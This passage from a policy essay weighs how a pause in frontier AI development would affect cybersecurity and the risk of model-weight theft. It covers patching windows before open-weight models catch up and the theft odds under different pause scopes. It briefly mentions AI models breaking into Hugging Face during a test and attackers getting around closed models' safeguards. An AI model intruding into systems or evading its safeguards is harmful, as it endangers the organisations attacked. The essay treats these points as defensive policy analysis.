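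Rivals can also learn from what laboratories publish, or just from seeing that something is possible. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several laboratories likewise built reasoning models after OpenAI released its first. During a pause, rivals would have fewer new results to imitate, unless researchers used the time to publish. Keeping papers private would do very little to protect model weights and could slow the safety research that a pause is partly meant for.

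### AI in attack and defence

In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Within weeks, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. But defenders can use the same abilities, as Anthropic did when it repaired more than 18,000 flaws in its own systems.

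Developers have an advantage because they can use their newest models before anyone else. Barry estimates that they have about six or seven months before attackers can download an open-weight model that is equally good at cybersecurity. A laboratory that finds a flaw with its new model and repairs it within three months finishes before attackers have such a model. If a supplier needs a year to repair the same flaw, attackers would have five or six months to exploit it. Attackers who get around a closed model's safeguards can start sooner.

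Laboratories therefore need to repair flaws as well as find them quickly. Gekker and colleagues write that cost, limited staff and the difficulty of fitting repairs into existing systems can delay or block available fixes. They also warn that AI can spread new flaws by writing insecure code. More capable AI helps a well-organised laboratory much more than one that delays repairs.

If one country paused, its defenders would gradually lose their advantage over attackers. After six or seven months, attackers could have tools as good as the defenders', and later they might have better ones. Defenders could switch to a rival's published models, but attackers would get those models at the same time.

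If every country paused AI development, attackers' tools could still catch up with today's best models, but would then improve much more slowly, as people found better ways to use existing models. Defenders could use today's best models to search the same systems repeatedly and fix most of the flaws those models can find. When development continues, each new model may expose flaws that the previous one missed. A general pause would therefore give slow defenders a better chance to catch up.

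### Pauses by one developer, one country or all leading countries

If only one developer pauses, a thief can target its competitors instead. Suppose that three companies have equally good models and that a state has a 10 per cent chance of stealing from each in a year, which gives it about a 27 per cent chance of getting at least one model. If one company makes theft of its model impossible, the state's chance falls only to 19 per cent, so most of the danger to everyone else remains. A competitor may also overtake the paused company within a few months, making the company's old weights a less attractive target.

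A pause by all American developers would deal with this problem, but the US lead over China would limit how long it could last. There is no agreement on how large a lead is enough. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could slow down, and none had a clear answer. Qian thinks fear of losing a race to China makes any lead seem too small. If so, the government might end a pause after the quick security fixes but before the slow work was finished. A pause of a few months, after years of preparation, would be easier to defend and would fit within most estimates of the lead.

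If all the leading countries stopped, no rival could lawfully overtake the paused developers, so the pause could last as long as the security work required. But the best weights would keep their value during the pause, and a government that planned to cheat would have a strong reason to steal them. With stolen weights, it could begin secret work at the frontier instead of several months behind, and it might need fewer chips than it would to train such a model from scratch.

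The terms of the halt would affect that temptation. If each country had to stop at its present level, China would remain behind for as long as the agreement lasted, and stealing an American model would be its quickest way to catch up. If countries that were behind could catch up first, the advantage of theft would disappear within a year or so, and Beijing would probably find the terms easier to accept. In the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the policy researcher Kendra Schaefer argues that China takes the dangers of AI seriously but rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem. The United States would have to give up its lead, however, which American officials might find as hard to accept as China would find permanent second place.
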